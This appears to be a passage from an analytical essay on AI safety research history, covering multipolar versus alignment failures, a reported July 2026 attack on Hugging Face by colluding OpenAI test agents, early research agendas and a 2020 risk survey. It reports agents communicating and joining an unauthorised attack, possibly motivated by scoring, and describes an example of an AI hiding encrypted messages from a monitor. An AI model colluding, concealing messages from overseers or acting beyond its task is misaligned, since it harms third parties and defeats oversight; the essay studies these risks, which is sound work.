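The best reply to Yudkowsky is that he assumes systems capable enough to check one another's promises. Earlier, weaker systems might not be able to, and people who still controlled the computers could reward one system for exposing another. His argument also assumes that every system is misaligned. If one of five equally powerful systems served humanity, it could bargain on our behalf, and a fifth of the world's resources might be plenty to keep everyone alive. People would then have good reason to care how well their system could bargain, which is part of what Critch wanted researchers to study. Critch could also accept Yudkowsky's prediction and treat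 it as a reason to study how machines come to make deals that exclude people.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The two kinds of failure can be hard to separate. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

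OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company. Unless the agents that joined the attack misunderstood what the test allowed, they weren't trying to do what their operator wanted, so each of them was misaligned in Christiano's sense. If all 1,200 agents had understood what OpenAI wanted and tried to do it, there would have been no attack. Christiano also worries about systems that learn to pursue a measure of success, and the motive METR describes resembles that. But that motive is weak evidence of what the agents would do elsewhere because, as Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a very wide range of motives can lead a capable system to do well in training.

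The incident may also be a single/multi failure, with one operator and many systems. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a thousand would start an attack on its own. Among 1,200 agents that really were isolated, there would be a 70% chance of at least one attacker, but only about one on average. If the agents can communicate, that one may recruit hundreds. Someone who tested a single agent would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

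But if most of the agents would have attacked alone, their messages explain much less. Researchers can't tell which is true from the number that joined. They would have to run the same agents under the same conditions without any contact and count how many attacked.

The attack is most reasonably described as both an alignment failure and a multipolar failure. It required misaligned agents, and the contact between them may well have made it much larger. This supports Critch and Krueger's view that research on one person and one AI system can miss important dangers. It doesn't support Critch's further claim that systems loyal to different owners could destroy humanity through competition, because all the agents belonged to one company.

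It is also only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. Hundreds of agents without superhuman intelligence cooperated in something their operator had not asked for. But they were all taking the same kind of test and may have had the same goal, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be for rivals dividing up the world.

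## What safety researchers worked on before 2020

Critch complained in 2021 that almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. Older research agendas, in which a group lists the problems it wants people to solve, are the most convenient documents for testing this claim about output. Agendas record plans rather than hours worked, and one influential paper can matter more than a long list. But their authors wrote them before anyone had accused the field of leaving something out, so they had no reason to make their interests look broad.

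### The five agendas

Critch and Krueger name five earlier agendas:

- Soares and Fallenstein, at MIRI in 2014, wanted to know how to build a machine that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to keep the machine correctable when its designers make mistakes.
- Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered economics and law as well as computer science. Their article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities.
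- Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical problems about accidents in machine learning.
- Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight problems, also for MIRI.
- Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), asked how to create agents that act on their user's intentions, and proposed training them on human feedback.

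Most of this work resembled the household cleaning robot example in the agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells. The robot should not cause damage while it cleans or exploit loopholes in how its owner scores it. It should not stick its mop into an electrical socket while looking for a faster way to mop, and it should still behave sensibly in surroundings unlike those it trained in. Because its owner can't watch it all day, it also has to learn from occasional supervision. None of these five problems concerns what happens when other people have robots too.

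Three of the later critics helped write these agendas. Christiano co-wrote the one with the cleaning robot, Critch the one by Taylor and colleagues, and Krueger the 2018 one. When Critch and Krueger said that the field had concentrated on one person and one AI system, they were partly describing their own earlier work, which makes it harder to dismiss their complaint as a caricature by people who hadn't read the research.

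However, Critch and Krueger tested only half of the complaint when they compared the agendas. They checked whether each agenda addressed several people, but didn't discuss whether it considered interactions between several AI systems.

### One problem in thirty-three

A problem involves another party if it would disappear in a world with only one AI system and one person. Predicting which jobs AI will automate first is such a problem, because a world with one person has no labour market. Stopping a robot from fooling its owner is not, because the robot could do that even if the two were alone.

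The rule applies to each problem as originally stated. If another party appears only in an example, as a later version of the same machine, or as someone who might get hurt, the problem goes in a separate column for doubtful cases.

| Agenda | Problems | Involve another party | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Russell and colleagues: computer science | 4 | 1 | 0 |
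| Russell and colleagues: economics, law and policy | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Amodei and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Taylor and colleagues | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The first row includes fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. The rows for Russell and colleagues cover the numbered items in their short-term priorities. The last agenda gets a single entry because it is organised around one question.)

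Outside economics, law and policy, only one of the 33 technical problems clearly involves another party. That problem is security, meaning how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating an AI system. Another ten are doubtful, and counting them would raise the total to 11, so the result depends heavily on how one classifies them.

### The doubtful cases

Six of them come from Soares and Fallenstein. Two of these concern counterfactuals, or what would have happened if a machine had acted differently. In their example, a machine plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). A machine using ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so it defects, and both machines end up with 1. But two exact copies always make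 the same move, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each.

Soares and Fallenstein ask what the machine should do if its opponent makes the same move only 98% of the time. If it treats its own move as evidence about the other's, cooperating yields 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 on average, and defecting yields 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. Cooperating remains better as long as the two moves match more than about 71% of the time.

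This could clearly help people who want to know how machines with different owners might cooperate. But Soares and Fallenstein say that game theory "informs, but does not define" the area. A machine alone in the world would still face the problem, because it would have to work out what would happen if it took actions it isn't going to take.

Two more of their problems concern how a machine can trust a more intelligent machine that it builds. The parent can't predict everything its successor will do, because if it could, it would be just as intelligent. Parent and successor are supposed to want the same thing, so this is closer to a problem about self-improvement than to one about rivals. The other two problems are how a machine can learn what its operators want, which has the footnote about serving all of humanity, and how to give a machine a reason to have little effect on the world.

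The best doubtful case comes from Taylor and colleagues. One AI system draws pictures of cats, and a second checks that the first isn't hiding messages for a third in the tiny colour variations that normally look like random noise. The first two systems both know the third's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the third can read. An encrypted message also looks like random noise, so the second system can't detect it even if it is more intelligent than the first.

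This is an early description of collusion between AI systems, which became one of the main topics of multi-agent safety. Taylor and colleagues used it to argue more generally that some bad behaviour is easier to carry out than to detect. They wanted to solve the problem of how one overseer, such as a human, can judge one system's work.

They also imagine a system that builds a house for a homeless family with materials stripped from the neighbours' houses. The neighbours matter only because the operator wouldn't want them harmed. They have no AI system of their own and no say in what this one does. Critch and Krueger's complaint was largely about the questions that arise once people like the neighbours have both.

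On balance, most of the ten look like single/single problems that only incidentally involve another party. The count therefore supports Critch and Krueger fairly well for these agendas, though the sample is small and they chose it themselves.

### Research on several machines

One of the ten is listed as doubtful, but it refers to work that deserves more credit. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and five colleagues, including Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, studied programs that can read each other's code before they play a game. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the group found programs that cooperate reliably in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and that no opponent can exploit. The group also demonstrated the idea with working software. People at the centre of AI safety had thus produced a technical result about several AI systems six years before ARCHES.

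Some researchers had therefore worked on the subject, but on a small scale. Their work belongs to agent foundations, which Critch takes to include game theory. In 2020 he guessed that about half of the world's progress in that area came from MIRI's few researchers, and he named groups at Duke and Cornell as the other main sources of the work he valued. The programs also played against one another, with no human taking part.

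Critch classified each research area by the simplest situation it applies to, so he labeled agent foundations as involving no humans and one machine. Someone who counted papers by those labels would miss that area's results on cooperation.

A keyword count would have the opposite fault of including too many papers. Taylor and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a person and a machine as two players in a game. Both want to achieve the person's goals, but only the person knows those goals. A search for "game" or "cooperative" would find this work, although the game has only one human and one AI. A reliable count would require someone to read each paper and decide what the players represent.

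### Economics, law and war

All eleven items that Russell and colleagues list under economics, law and policy pass the test. The researchers ask which jobs AI will automate, whether it will concentrate income, who should pay when a self-driving car hits someone, and how to reconcile surveillance with a right to privacy. They also ask whether autonomous weapons might make governments less reluctant to fight, or start "accidental" battles and wars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have called the weapons question structural, and it was in print four years before their article.

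These items pass the test easily, because nearly any question about society would. Most of them concern the effects of AI on people, not competition between powerful AI systems or between their makers. The computer science part comes closest to discussing such competition in a remark about security. As AI systems become connected to one another, they will have to decide which others to trust, so Russell and colleagues suggest research on how machines could establish trust and reputation.

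Across the five agendas, nearly all the questions involving several parties went to economists, lawyers and political scientists, while computer scientists got questions about a single system. Taylor and colleagues followed the same division. They referred readers wanting a more general overview, including other disciplines, to Russell and colleagues.

In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda on AI governance, which gave social scientists an agenda of their own. It was a source for the idea that AI could contribute to a catastrophic war, which researchers took seriously enough to include in a survey two years later. Anyone who reads only the technical agendas will therefore underestimate how much the wider field thought about competition and conflict. But governance researchers didn't usually design algorithms, so their work doesn't answer a complaint about which algorithms people designed.

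### What researchers believed in August 2020

Researchers may not work on the risks they think are most dangerous. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online survey to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. The researchers worked independently or at organisations including MIRI, CHAI, Mila, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The results appeared in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

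The researchers had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's book.
- **Influence-seeking:** several influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, as in Part II of Christiano's essay.
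- **Easy-to-measure goals:** humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future, as in Part I.
- **War:** people deliberately fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without advances in AI.
- **Misuse:** one or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The single hostile system was not far ahead of the rest, although it should have been if most researchers had held the stereotype that Christiano attacked. The middle half of the estimates for that scenario ran from 5% to 20%.

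Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher, while 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their confidence in their answers was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing answers at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about fair dice).

Much of the worry was still about misaligned AI. The median researcher gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%. That left about half for war, misuse and everything else, a much larger share than these dangers had in the technical agendas.

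These answers are limited evidence about earlier years because three of the five critical statements were already public by August 2020, including the essay that supplied two of the scenarios. 69% of the researchers said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system scenario since their first year in the field, which fits the critics' view that this scenario used to be more dominant. But that figure relies on researchers' memories of their earlier views, and some may have lowered their estimate only because they now expected another disaster to come first.

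Clarke, Carlier and Schuett thought the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, even though researchers considered them about equally likely. They were claiming that the other scenarios were neglected, in the sense of getting too little work for the size of the danger. The likelihood estimates come from their survey, but the claim about scrutiny is their own judgement. They weren't complete outsiders, since Clarke and Carlier each co-wrote one of the later clarifications discussed in earlier sections.

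In the comments under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of the three researchers who ran the survey advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios could overlap. For example, an influence-seeking AI system might take over during a war. The survey also listed no scenario in which competition ruins people even though their AI systems do what they want. Critch's stories about the Production Web came out the year after respondents answered, so anyone who already feared something similar may have put it under "other".

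### Reasons to leave other parties out

Researchers who thought war was as likely as a hostile superintelligence could still have good reasons to work on the safety of a single AI system. The agendas state some of these reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment specifically. They called methods for proving that software is correct "absolutely crucial", but left them out because many people were already working on them. So a topic's absence from the list doesn't show that they thought it unimportant. They could have made a similar case for leaving out multi-agent learning, which many computer scientists studied for other reasons, but they don't give this as their reason.

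They also concentrated on research that people can't safely leave to machines, such as how to make an AI system accept correction. A system with a reason to deceive its makers is a bad choice for that research, so people have to understand the problem before they build such a system. Research on how rival systems interact looks easier to delegate, as Shulman argued in 2021, but only if trustworthy systems arrive before competition causes a disaster.

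Soares and Fallenstein argued for research on a single machine partly because of a structural danger, a race between AI teams. They feared that people might learn to build a very powerful AI system before anyone knew how to align it, and that teams would then have incentives to cut corners. They took this as a reason to study alignment instead of intelligence in general. The critics could fairly reply that this research might make the race safer without making it less likely.

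They also warned that operators with total control of a superintelligence would have "unprecedented power", and said designers should consider the interests of all humanity. They then largely set the ethical questions aside and decided not to work on this danger, which involves many people.

A more general defence is that scientists usually begin with the simplest case. Critch agreed that work on one person and one AI was "a good first step". But he pointed out that researchers who made AI more capable had also seen their work as a step towards safe and useful products, and had for years thought too little about safety.

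The wording of the agendas suggests that the field was slow to move beyond the simple case of a machine serving its operators or user. The goal in 2014 was to learn the operators' preferences, in 2016 to serve their interests, and in 2018 to act on the user's intentions. It would be unfair to call this complacency, because four years isn't long and nobody had solved the simple case. But researchers who wait for a full solution before looking at harder cases may wait a very long time.

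The intended readers may also have influenced the agendas. Critch and Krueger note that most work relevant to human extinction also applies to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it with everyday examples. Amodei and colleagues were writing about accidents in real machine-learning systems, and a cleaning robot was more likely to interest other machine-learning researchers than a breakdown of relations between armed powers. Researchers may have discussed a wider range of risks in private.

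### Problems that fall between the disciplines

The best defence of the technical agendas is probably that governance researchers worked on the topics those agendas left out. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of arms control, and political scientists usually can't improve a learning algorithm, so if each group works on what it knows, the technical agendas will look narrow even when the field as a whole covers everything.

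Dividing the work between diplomats and engineers works less well for problems that need both kinds of knowledge. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha offers Beta some control over how Alpha uses the technology, in exchange for similar control over Beta's use. Diplomats can write this agreement, but someone then has to build a system that enforces it.

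The simplest version runs only if several people enter their passwords. Deciding who should be able to switch it off is harder. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance of wanting to stop the system on any given day. If any one partner can stop it, a system with ten partners will stop on about 10% of days, and one with a hundred on about 63%. If everyone has to agree, it will almost never stop, even when most partners are alarmed. Critch and Krueger note that the system would be useless if partners interrupted it too often, and that access to the off switch would be dangerous if the wrong person got it.

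Critch also argued that regulators depend on existing technical research, because governments seldom require what looks impossible. If the necessary method is still ten years of research away, a company can say, perhaps sincerely, that a demand is unrealistic. This objection is much harder to make once researchers have published a working method. Critch thought that preparing for regulators' demands was the most useful thing a computer scientist could do to prevent extinction.

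If he is right, governance researchers couldn't have handled the subject alone, because some of their proposals would need technical work that the alignment agendas had left out. Russell and colleagues came closest to recognising this when they wrote that the whole effort had to be interdisciplinary, but they put most of the questions about several parties in one part of their list and most of the engineering in another.

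### After 2020

Surveys of technical safety became somewhat broader in the next few years. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* contrasts the cleaning-robot agenda with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and others, which also covers how to monitor AI systems and their effects on larger systems. The agendas on cooperative AI and multi-agent risk were broader still. But we can't tell from a broader definition of safety how many people work on each part of it.
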